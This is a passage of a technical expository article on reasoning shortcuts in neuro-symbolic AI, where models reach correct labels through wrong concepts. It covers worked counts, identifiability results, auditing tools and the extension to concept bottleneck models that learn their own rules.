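# Reasoning shortcuts and concept quality in neural networks without explicit knowledge

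## Concepts, rules and correct answers reached through wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a machine-learning model gives answers that are correct under a known rule but misidentifies the things the rule refers to. Researchers study it mainly in neuro-symbolic AI, a field that combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules written in logic or arithmetic. In the standard example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian on the road or a red light ahead. If its vision system identifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops for pedestrians, because a red light is also a reason to stop. Someone who observes only when the car stops and goes won't notice the error.

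A few terms make the example precise. A *concept* is a human-understandable property of an input, such as "a pedestrian is present". The *ground-truth concept* is the value that actually holds for the scene, as opposed to the value the model assigns. The *label* is the final answer the model learns to predict, here "stop" or "go". *Prior knowledge* is the rule that links concepts to labels, which people write down and supply to the model. For the car it reads

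(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop,

where ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when".

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) extends the example by having engineers reuse the same vision system in an autonomous ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may cross red lights but must still stop for people. The table covers every possible scene.

| Actual scene | Concepts the model assigns | Action under the ordinary rule | Correct action in an emergency | Ambulance's action in an emergency |
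|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The model is right in all four rows under the ordinary rule, and there are no other rows, so more driving footage of the same kind would not expose the error. Once the rule changes, the ambulance drives at pedestrians in both scenes that contain them. The emergency is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it comes from conditions or combinations that did not occur in training, although the pictures may look just like those in training.

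Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) point out in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that besides risking accidents, the affected car would explain itself wrongly. Asked why it stopped for a pedestrian, it would report a red light. Formal verification would also be less useful. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be worth little if "pedestrian" never becomes true when a person steps into the road. The overview also notes that a reasoning shortcut does no harm if the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the rule, on data like the training data.

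The driving task has a real dataset, introduced in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Xu, Yang and colleagues collected 22,924 five-second dashcam clips of busy streets and had people mark which of four actions were possible in each clip and which of 21 explanations applied, such as a green traffic light or a person in the way. Later researchers treated the explanations as concepts and wrote traffic rules that use them. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained a neuro-symbolic model on this task using only the action labels. It had an F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, of 71.4 out of 100 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept annotations to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score slightly, to 68.2.

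These are averages over all 21 concepts, so they do not show that this model confused pedestrians with red lights in particular. Even training with annotations reached only about 60, so some of the shortfall probably reflects a hard vision problem and patchy annotations. But the gap of about twenty points is large, and the researchers' error breakdown showed that, for certain actions, the model trained on labels alone assigned the same combination of concepts to every scene, which fits the diagnosis.

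### One dashcam image, three kinds of model

How much of this account makes sense depends on how the model is built. For example, a dashcam frame might show a pedestrian on a crossing and no red light.

A *neuro-symbolic predictor* handles the frame in two steps. A neural network, the *concept extractor*, turns the pixels into a probability for each concept. An *inference layer* then applies the prior knowledge to those probabilities. In an example from the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, the extractor outputs 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". If the inference layer uses probabilistic logic and treats the concepts as independent, "go" requires that there is no red light and no pedestrian, which has probability (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08, and "stop" has the remaining 0.92.

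Those concept values are wrong for our frame, which shows a pedestrian and no red light. If we swap the two numbers, so that "pedestrian" gets 0.9 and "red light" 0.2, the concepts are right and the probability of "stop" is still 0.92. Training of this kind adjusts the extractor to make the correct label more probable, and on this frame both readings do equally well. Nothing else in ordinary training would separate them, because developers usually supply only images and labels. Annotating every concept in every image is expensive, so the concepts stay unsupervised. The rule supplies their names but does not guarantee their meanings, though it is easy to assume that it does.

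A *concept bottleneck model* also passes through named concepts, but it learns the step from concepts to label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept. They train each unit to match human annotations, and a further, usually simple, part of the network learns to compute the label from those units alone. On our frame, the "pedestrian" unit should respond strongly, and learned weights, rather than a hand-written traffic rule, should turn that response into "stop". Because the image can affect the answer only through the named units, a user can overwrite one of them, for example by setting "pedestrian" to absent, and see how the answer changes. The network that Xu and colleagues designed for their dataset does not allow this, because it predicts explanations alongside the actions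 instead of computing the actions from them.

In its original form the bottleneck model has supervision on both concepts and labels. One of the training schemes that Koh and colleagues describe minimises

label error + λ × concept error,

where the number λ sets how much the annotations count. As λ shrinks to zero, the objective becomes that of an ordinary network, and the units in the narrow layer keep their names only in the designer's notes. This is a practical matter, because annotations are often scarce. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, annotate only a handful of concepts for the bottleneck models they test, and they note that with none at all such a model would be equivalent to a plain neural network.

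That plain network is the *black-box network*. It maps the frame directly to "stop", and its training supervises only that label. No one has designated a unit as "pedestrian" or supplied a rule. The network's activations may still carry information about pedestrians, but a researcher has to recover it afterwards with a *readout*, a procedure that estimates concept values from the activations. The researcher might find, as in an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a filter (a small learned pattern detector) that responds to both red lights and pedestrians without distinguishing them. This resembles the misreading in the neuro-symbolic car, though it is less clear whether the same name should apply.

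### Not the same as relying on the background

"Shortcut" already had an established meaning in machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their best-known case is a network that classifies cows correctly on grass but fails when they appear elsewhere, because it used the grass as a cue. In another, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible in the image. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could make fairly good predictions without learning much about the disease.

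As a toy example, they also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Only this out-of-distribution test could reveal the problem, since shape and location gave the same answers on all the other images.

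Later work has revised part of that account. Geirhos and colleagues reported that image networks rely heavily on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Earlier tests had set visual cues against each other, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately. It found that the standard image networks rely mostly on local shape. The background problem has persisted. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found frequent reliance on spurious correlations even among the best. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats this reliance as an important cause of hallucinated objects, where a model reports something absent from the picture because the setting usually contains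 it. That work uses fairly small open models, with up to nine billion parameters.

A reasoning shortcut differs from all of these because the mistake is in the concept the model assigns. Grass has nothing to do with being a cow, and a metal token has nothing to do with pneumonia, but a pedestrian is a good reason to stop. The car in the driving example responds to the right part of the image and correctly stops, even though it assigns the pedestrian the wrong concept.

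The causes also differ. An ordinary shortcut, such as using grass to recognize cows, needs a skewed dataset, and adding pictures of cows on beaches would do much to remove it. Gaps in the data make reasoning shortcuts more likely too, but these shortcuts can persist even when the data are complete, because the rule can give correct labels from wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a task in which the label is whether three binary concepts contain an odd number of ones, using a training set that contained every combination. They trained three neuro-symbolic architectures repeatedly until they had 30 near-optimal models of each, and every model had acquired a reasoning shortcut. The rate fell to zero when they constrained the models so that each predicted concept could depend only on its own ground-truth counterpart. This constraint works for concepts that are easy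 to process separately, like individual digits, but the concepts in a street scene are harder to separate.

*Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019), a paper on question answering, uses the term differently, for models that find an answer without combining the several pieces of evidence the question requires. From here on, "reasoning shortcut" means only that a model reaches correct labels through wrong concepts under a supplied rule.

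### When there is no rule to satisfy

Most neural networks in use have no supplied rule, so it matters in practice whether the idea of a reasoning shortcut applies to them. Bortolotti and colleagues, who developed the rsbench benchmark suite, write that for purely neural models, reasoning shortcuts are "not well-defined as knowledge is not explicitly encoded in such architectures". They also hold that determining the quality of the concepts these models learn is just as important as evaluating reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models.

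Researchers can assess the concept quality of a black-box network even though the term "reasoning shortcut" does not apply to it. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model applies a rule to wrong concepts and still gets the correct labels. A black-box network has neither a rule nor concepts that a rule refers to. *Concept quality* is how well a model's concepts, whether explicit or read out afterwards, match a stated set of ground-truth concepts. Assessing it requires no rule, only scenes in which people have marked the pedestrians and the red lights, and some way of estimating what the network registers in each. A driving network that merges pedestrians and red lights has poor concepts by this standard, which matters to anyone planning to reuse those concepts in an ambulance.

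Consistency is easy to achieve, and it does not establish that the measurement can be made well, or that a poor score means the same thing for a black-box network as for a neuro-symbolic one. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list as an open problem whether large pretrained models suffer from reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and they expect that the theory will need extending before it covers models that are not neuro-symbolic predictors. The questions are therefore which parts of the diagnosis still apply when a network has to learn the rule itself, which apply when it has neither a rule nor named concepts, and what we can find out about the concepts inside it.

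## Theory: how a fixed rule makes a reasoning shortcut definable

The formal definition of a reasoning shortcut starts with where the training data come from. In the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, every input x has ground-truth concepts, which a function f* recovers from x. A second function, β*, maps those concepts to a label according to the prior knowledge. In the car example, f* maps a dashcam frame to a pair such as (pedestrian = 1, red light = 0), and β* maps that pair to "stop".

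In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the concept extractor f and the inference layer β correspond to f* and β*. The extractor outputs a probability for each *concept vector*, a complete assignment of values to the concepts. Because β applies the prior knowledge, it agrees with β* whenever the concepts are certain. The training score is highest when β(f(x)) and β*(f*(x)) give the same label probabilities throughout the training distribution. If the rule gives several concept vectors the same label, this can happen even when f is very different from f*, and even with infinite data.

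It is awkward to compare f and f* directly, because both take images as input. Marconato and colleagues instead use the *concept remapping* α, which shows what the model reports in place of each ground-truth concept vector g:

α(g) = the average of f(x) over all inputs x whose ground-truth concepts are g.

If the extractor predicts a red light in every frame that shows only a pedestrian, then α(pedestrian only) = red light only. If it does so in 70% of those frames and predicts a pedestrian in the rest, α(pedestrian only) is a 70/30 mixture of the two. A remapping is *deterministic* if it contains no mixtures. A perfect extractor's remapping is the identity map.

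A concept remapping α is a reasoning shortcut for the inference layer β if three conditions hold:

1. α is not the identity.
2. Some extractor that the network could learn produces α.
3. β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the *training support*, which is the set of concept vectors that occur in the training data.

The first two columns of the driving table in the previous section show such an α. It maps both scenes with a pedestrian to "red light only" and leaves the other two unchanged.

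Labels have to be correct only on the training support, but α has to match the identity on every concept vector. A model that reads every training scene correctly can therefore still have a reasoning shortcut if it misreads a combination it never saw. Marconato and colleagues had defined a shortcut in 2023 as an extractor's concept distribution that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true one. Defining shortcuts in terms of α makes them easier to count, because there are only finitely many deterministic remappings.

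This definition requires three things. First, there must be a stated set of concepts with a true value for every input, since g would otherwise have no meaning. Second, the model must assign values to that same set of concepts, because a map can be the identity only if it goes from a set to itself. The 2023 paper lists this as an assumption. Third, β must be known, because the test for correct labels applies it to α(g). If the network also learned β, a wrong rule could compensate for wrong concepts. The next section covers this case, called a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

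Most of the theory also relies on three assumptions about the data. *Completeness* means the label depends on the input only through the concepts. *Extrapolability* means each input has one definite concept vector, and *determinism* means each concept vector has one definite label. These assumptions are reasonable for clean images of digits and a rule of arithmetic, but less realistic for street scenes, where a parked van may hide most of a pedestrian.

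### Counting shortcuts in a two-bit task

Under these assumptions, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

(the number of learnable deterministic α with β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training support) − 1,

where the −1 removes the identity. The overview works through a case small enough to check by hand. Each image shows two bits, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. There are four concept vectors and a remapping can send each of them to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic remappings. Correct labels restrict the choice as follows.

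| Ground-truth bits | Label | Where α may send them |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |

With two choices in each of four rows, 2⁴ = 16 remappings preserve every label. One is the identity and the other 15 are reasoning shortcuts.

One of the 15 shortcuts maps both matching pairs to (0, 0) and both differing pairs to (0, 1). Its first predicted bit is always 0, and its second is the XOR of the true bits. The extractor, which was supposed to do only perception, therefore does all the reasoning, and the inference layer copies the second bit as its answer.

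The count falls sharply if the network processes each bit separately. Each bit then has four possible functions (keep it, flip it, always report 0, always report 1), which makes 16 combinations. A constant function cannot work, because the true label changes whenever either bit changes. Flipping only one bit would invert every label. This leaves keeping both bits, which is correct, and flipping both, which is the only remaining shortcut.

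The same reasoning gives a general formula for the number of remappings when the data is complete and the extractor is unrestricted. If M concept vectors lead to the same label, each can be mapped to any of the M, so that label contributes a factor of M^M. The two-concept driving rule has three vectors for "stop" and one for "go", which gives 3³ × 1¹ = 27 remappings, of which 26 are shortcuts, including the one that reads every pedestrian as a red light.

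### Three bits, and why the candidates matter

Bortolotti and colleagues count the solutions to two three-bit tasks in rsbench. In one, the label is the AND of the bits, which is 1 only if all three are 1. In the other, it is their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. With all eight combinations in the training set, AND has 6 solutions and XOR has 24. With a single training example, XOR has 192, and AND has 48 if the example is positive and 336 if it is negative.

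They do not state how many candidate maps these figures come from, but the constraints in their appendix imply 384. Each predicted bit depends on exactly one true bit, a different one for each, which allows 3! = 6 arrangements. Each predicted bit also has one of the four functions above, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations per arrangement and 6 × 64 = 384 maps in total. All five published counts follow from this set of maps.

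| Task | Training data | Which candidates give correct labels | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All eight combinations | Every bit kept, in any arrangement | 6 |
| XOR | All eight combinations | Every bit kept or flipped, with an even number of flips | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| XOR | One example | Half of all candidates | 192 |
| AND | One positive example | Those that report 1 for all three bits | 384 ÷ 8 = 48 |
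| AND | One negative example | All the others | 384 − 48 = 336 |

These totals include the intended map, whereas the formula in the 2026 overview subtracts it. Subtracting it leaves 5 shortcuts for AND and 23 for XOR when the data are complete. The single-example totals also contain some duplicates, because a predicted bit that is always 1 behaves the same whichever true bit it nominally depends on.

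All five AND shortcuts predict the right bits in the wrong positions. If the architecture ties each predicted bit to its own image, AND has no shortcuts left, but XOR still has three. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that XOR is the more ambiguous rule because of its symmetries, and among these candidates it is. But the order reverses if the extractor can map each triple of bits to any triple. Seven of the eight triples have the label 0 under AND, so 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings preserve its labels, compared with 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for XOR. How ambiguous a rule is therefore depends on which mistakes the network can make.

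A count also measures only how many solutions exist, not how likely training is to reach any one of them, so a task with 23 shortcuts need not be worse in practice than a task with 5.

### When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

Counting deterministic remappings leaves out mixtures of them, and there can be infinitely many mixtures. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that for methods based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of deterministic solutions is also a solution, although a particular architecture may be unable to represent it. For example, a model might split its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0) and still predict an XOR label of 1 with certainty.

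Such mixtures are harmless to the theory if they are built only from solutions that the count already includes. The danger is a mixture that gets the labels right even though its ingredients do not. *Extremality* is an assumption about the inference layer that excludes this. Take two concept vectors c and c′ whose most probable labels differ, and any weight λ strictly between 0 and 1. Extremality requires

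max over y of β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)[y] < max( max over y of β(c)[y], max over y of β(c′)[y] ),

where β(·)[y] is the probability the inference layer gives to label y. In words, a model cannot be fully confident of its label while hedging between concepts that imply different labels. If the task is to add two digits, (0, 1) implies a sum of 1 and (0, 2) implies a sum of 2. With probabilistic logic, a 60/40 mixture of the two gives the better-supported sum a probability of 0.6, whereas either vector alone would give its own sum a probability of 1. The condition holds for probabilistic logic and for certain forms of fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth.

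Marconato and colleagues restate an identifiability theorem from 2025. A solution is *identifiable* if the training objective and data determine it uniquely, up to stated harmless changes. The theorem assumes completeness, extrapolability, determinism and extremality. Under these assumptions, if there are no deterministic reasoning shortcuts, then every predictor that attains the maximum likelihood on the labels has the identity as its concept remapping, and its extractor equals f* on the data. Ruling out the deterministic shortcuts, of which there are finitely many, is therefore enough to rule out infinitely many wrong solutions.

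The theorem is useful mainly because it reduces the problem to the count, and a count of zero is hard to achieve. An unrestricted extractor can map any concept vector missing from the training data to any other, which immediately creates shortcuts. Even with complete data, avoiding shortcuts would require the rule to give every concept vector its own label, and the driving rule has four concept vectors but only two labels. Some restriction on the extractor or some extra supervision is therefore nearly always necessary. The theorem also assumes a model that fits unlimited data perfectly, and it does not bound the concept error of a model that only comes close to this. According to the 2023 paper, if determinism fails, there may be mixed solutions unrelated to any deterministic one, and they may be the only solutions.

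*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical learning theory to compare two average losses. *Label risk* is the average of −log(probability of the correct label), and *concept risk* is the average of −log(probability of the correct concept vector). The paper defines *knowledge complexity* as the number of concept vectors that the rule excludes once the label is known, averaged over the labels in the data. If there are |C| concept vectors, the maximum is |C| − 1, reached only if every label that occurs allows exactly one vector. In two-bit XOR, each label excludes two of the four vectors, so the complexity is 2 and the maximum is 3. In the two-concept driving task, "go" excludes three vectors and "stop" excludes one, so the complexity is also 2 if the two actions are equally common.

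In the 2026 overview's restatement, some extractor has zero label risk and unbounded concept risk whenever knowledge complexity is below the maximum and the extractor is unrestricted. Concept risk uses a logarithmic loss, so it is infinite if a model gives zero probability to the right concepts in any scene that occurs with positive probability. For example, a driving model that wrongly assigns probability one to a red light whenever a pedestrian is present has infinite concept risk, even if it classifies every other scene correctly. The theorem shows that low label risk alone cannot bound concept risk, but it does not show that most concepts will be wrong.

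*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023), by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, gives a more encouraging result for a narrower class of tasks, in which the input has k similar parts, such as k digit images, and one extractor is applied to each part separately. The result requires the rule to give different labels to (c, …, c) and (c′, …, c′) whenever c and c′ differ. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are different, but XOR doesn't because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. The condition concerns repeated values because two copies of a digit misread in the same way can't cancel each other's errors in a sum, as the errors do when 2 + 3 is misread as 4 + 1. If the condition holds, then as the share of wrong labels goes to zero, the share of wrong concepts is at most on the order of the share of wrong labels raised to the power 1/k, which is the square root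 for two digits. A large enough finite training set then makes the concepts approximately correct with high probability. If the condition fails, an extractor can get every concept wrong and still produce only correct labels.

### Four causes and what can be done about them

Each part of the counting formula corresponds to a cause of reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues identified in 2023. The prior knowledge determines β*. The training data determine which concept vectors are in the support. The loss function determines which remappings count as optimal, and the architecture determines which remappings the network can learn. Applying the formula to variants of the two-bit XOR task shows how much each cause matters.

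| Variant | What changes | Solutions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task, unrestricted extractor | – | 16 | 15 |
| Label is 2 × first bit + second bit | Knowledge | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) never occurs in training | Data | 32 | 31 |
| Concepts must allow the image to be reconstructed | Loss | 4 | 3 |
| Loss includes the true concepts for (0, 0) | Loss | 8 | 7 |
| Each bit processed separately | Architecture | 2 | 1 |
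| Each bit processed separately, and one bit annotated | Architecture and loss | 1 | 0 |

Annotating only (0, 0) barely constrains an unrestricted extractor, which can fit the annotation and still confuse the other three pairs. If the architecture separates the bits, one annotated bit is enough to determine the correct concepts, because it rules out the flip. This helps explain why Marconato and colleagues describe concept supervision as the most direct remedy but an imperfect one. In the worst case, it requires annotating every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

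A digit example from the overview shows the role of the data. Suppose the training set contains only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and the same extractor reads every image. Six assignments of digits to the images of 2 and 3 give the first sum, and ten assignments to the images of 4 and 5 give the second, so 60 combined assignments fit. One of them reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. If we add 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, only the correct assignment fits, because the image of 5 must mean 5, which fixes 3 and 4, and 3 then fixes 2.

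Training on several tasks at once can also help, because the concepts then have to satisfy several rules. The overview pairs addition with multiplication, which reduces the 60 assignments for the original two examples to four. It states that only the intended reading remains, which is slightly too strong. A model that swaps 2 with 3 still gets a sum of 5 and a product of 6, since neither operation depends on order, and it can swap 4 with 5 in the same way. Something else has to rule out these swaps.

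*Prototypes* are a form of concept supervision that needs fewer labels. In the method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), developers label a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns a concept to a new input based on its distance from those examples in the network's internal space. According to the overview, prototypes reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept supervision would if each concept forms a separate cluster in that space. This assumption is plausible for digits but harder to defend for street scenes. In the overview's table of past results, both prototypes and concept supervision prevented all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple geometric objects, but neither prevented all of them on the dashcam dataset.

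### Auditing a task before training

A developer who has written down the rule and knows which combinations of concepts the data contain can use the formula, before training a network, to check whether correct labels would be enough to rule out reasoning shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues automated the count in a tool called countrss. It expresses the conditions on α as a logical formula with one solution for each admissible remapping, and a standard solver counts the solutions. Counting becomes difficult as the number of concepts grows, because k binary concepts have (2^k)^(2^k) deterministic remappings, which is 256 for two concepts, about 17 million for three and more than 10¹⁹ for four. The tool therefore works with restricted families of maps, such as the 384 above, and uses approximate counting for larger tasks.

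Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the audit as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for an assignment of concept names to the network's outputs, other than the intended one, that satisfies the rule. Their digit task MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix 0 and 1. The images of 2, 3 and 4 can then mean (2, 3, 4), (3, 2, 3) or (4, 1, 2), and the last two readings are shortcuts. Requiring a one-to-one mapping, so that no two outputs share a name, rules out both, because (3, 2, 3) uses 3 twice and (4, 1, 2) uses the 1 that already belongs to another image.

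They ran the audit on eight tasks from rsbench, with and without the one-to-one requirement, and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions.

| Task | Content | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | Handwritten bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Sums of even or of odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | Systems of equations | 4 | 0 |
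| Kandinsky | Patterns of coloured shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR | Rendered 3D objects | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | Real dashcam images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | Synthetic driving scenes | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The single shortcut in MNIST-XOR is the double flip from the two-bit example. In the driving tasks, even if the network never merged two concepts, there would still be at least 10,000 ways to mix up their names. The exact figures for the four non-digit tasks are less reliable because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up samples for each, and a fuller training set could remove some of the shortcuts. They also reduced the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8. A result of zero is more robust, since adding data can't create a shortcut that the existing constraints already exclude.

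Takemura and colleagues show that a task can have shortcuts even when no two concepts can be swapped. In their example, three outputs have the intended values 0, 1 and 2, and the rule requires each to be one more than the previous output, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two values breaks the rule, but rotating all three does not, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are both shortcuts. They also prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large task, though each of their capped searches took about half a second or less.

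An audit can also show which annotations to collect. In another of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy these constraints. Learning the true value of the first output leaves two of them, and also learning the second leaves one. On the real driving task, BDD-OIA, their repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs to eliminate the shortcuts, so the traffic rules had done almost nothing to determine what the concepts meant.

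On SDD-OIA the same procedure did not succeed within its limit of 100 steps, which they attribute to weak constraints. This result is hard to reconcile with the procedure, because each step fixes an output that was still free, so 21 steps should have been enough for 21 outputs. The failure may come from a problem with the implementation or the encoding of the task, and it is weaker evidence than the counts.

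Both kinds of audit take the written rule as input, so Takemura and colleagues limit their analysis to systems with explicit constraints and exclude representations that a network learns end to end.

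## Theory: what changes when the network learns the rule as well

A concept bottleneck model learns its rule from data, so there is no written rule to audit. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to such models, including those trained on labels alone, without concept annotations. Without those annotations, the training labels constrain only the combination β(α(g)), not α or β individually.

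### Concept units without names

In the neuro-symbolic car, the traffic rule names the concepts, so a "pedestrian" output that responds to red lights is wrong. The units of a bottleneck model trained on labels alone are anonymous. If the first unit turns on for red lights and the second for pedestrians, it would be arbitrary to call both wrong because the designer had listed pedestrians first. A unit can also work in reverse. Suppose the units are

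unit 1 = no red light, unit 2 = pedestrian,

and the model has learned the rule

(¬unit 1 ∨ unit 2) ⇔ stop,

where ¬ means "not". This model is right in all four scenes, and each unit tracks exactly one thing. An engineer could compare the units with some annotated images, work out what each one stands for, and then write the ambulance's emergency rule in terms of them.

Requiring α to be the identity would rule out this model, so the standard has to be looser. But it can't allow every remapping that a learned rule compensates for, because that would also allow the car that classifies every pedestrian as a red light.

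### Intended semantics

Bortolotti and colleagues make two demands. *Disentanglement* means that each learned concept corresponds to a single ground-truth concept, up to a relabelling that can be undone. *Generalisation* means that α and β together give the right label for every combination of concepts, including combinations missing from the training data. A model that meets both demands has the *intended semantics*. Formally, there must be a reordering P of the concepts and an invertible relabelling of each concept's values, written together as ψ, such that

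α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

The left-hand equation lets the extractor reorder the concepts and rename their values. The right-hand one requires the inference layer to undo both changes before applying the true rule β*. In the car example, P swaps the two concepts and ψ turns "red light" into "no red light".

A model can generalise perfectly without being disentangled. In the two-bit XOR task, suppose unit 1 encodes the first bit and unit 2 encodes the XOR of both. If the inference layer copies unit 2, the answer is right for all four inputs. The two units together also determine both bits, so no information is lost. But unit 2 depends on two ground-truth concepts at once, so neither concept's name fits it.

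### Wrong concepts, a wrong rule, or both

A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate it with pairs of handwritten digits, labelled 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The training set contains all the (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) pairs, but no (even, odd) pairs. A model can fit these data by encoding each digit only as even (0) or odd (1) and subtracting the second value from the first.

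| Digits | Learned concepts | Difference | Correct label | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (odd, odd) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (odd, even) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| (even, odd) | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | No |

Here both the concepts and the rule are wrong. The model has merged ten digits into two values, and it subtracts where it should add and take the remainder after dividing by 2. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such solutions to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on simple functions that fit the data. If a classifier has only two possible outputs, it can't return −1, so subtraction describes only three entries of its learned truth table, and training doesn't determine the fourth.

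If the fourth entry happened to be 1, the rule would be right and only the concepts would be wrong, as in an ordinary reasoning shortcut. The model would then label every pair correctly, but it still couldn't tell a 3 from a 7 if another task required it.

A model can also learn the right concepts but the wrong rule. It might recognise all ten digits but learn that the sum is odd only when the first digit is odd and the second is even. This can happen if training includes no pairs with an even first digit and an odd second digit. There are 25 such pairs, so if the inference layer can represent any truth table, 2²⁵ tables (about 34 million) fit the training data, and only one of them is correct. If every combination occurs in training and the concepts are correct, only the true rule fits the data.

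Annotating concepts can force the extractor to recognise the digits, but it leaves those 25 entries undetermined. Training the inference layer on true concepts and their labels determines the entries it covers, but the extractor can still learn an ordinary reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues conclude that many remedies developed for a fixed rule do not carry over, and they note that no one has yet analysed joint shortcuts with statistical learning theory.

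### Counting pairs of concepts and rules

The count from the previous section now runs over pairs. The number of deterministic joint reasoning shortcuts is

When the network learns the rule as well, the number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts is the number of deterministic pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training support, minus the number of pairs with the intended semantics.

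Two-bit XOR is again small enough to count the pairs of truth table and remapping by hand. There are 16 possible truth tables for β. If a table gives the label 1 to m of the four concept vectors, each of the two true vectors with label 1 can map to any of those m, and each of the two with label 0 can map to any of the other 4 − m. Each table therefore allows m²(4 − m)² remappings. Four tables have m = 1, six have m = 2 and four have m = 3, so the total is 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168 pairs. Eight of these have the intended semantics, because the bits can be in either order and each can be kept or flipped. The other 160 are joint shortcuts.

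| Variant of two-bit XOR | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Pairs that fit, learned rule | Intended semantics | Joint shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted extractor | 15 | 168 | 8 | 160 |
| (1, 1) never occurs in training | 31 | 384 | 8 | 376 |
| Concepts must allow the image to be reconstructed | 3 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Each bit processed separately | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Learning the rule usually adds shortcuts, but in the last row it removes one. With a fixed rule, flipping both bits is a shortcut because the rule already determines what 0 and 1 mean. With anonymous units, the flip only changes the labels. Marconato and colleagues write that every ordinary shortcut can also be viewed as a joint one, but this case is an exception under the formal definition.

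For the digit-parity task with a complete training set, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones when digits are "restricted to the range [0, 4]". The figure of 64 is puzzling at first, because 180 maps keep the labels correct when one extractor reads both images. Such an extractor must either preserve the parity of every digit or reverse it for every digit. There are 3³ × 2² = 108 maps that preserve parity and 2³ × 3² = 72 that reverse it.

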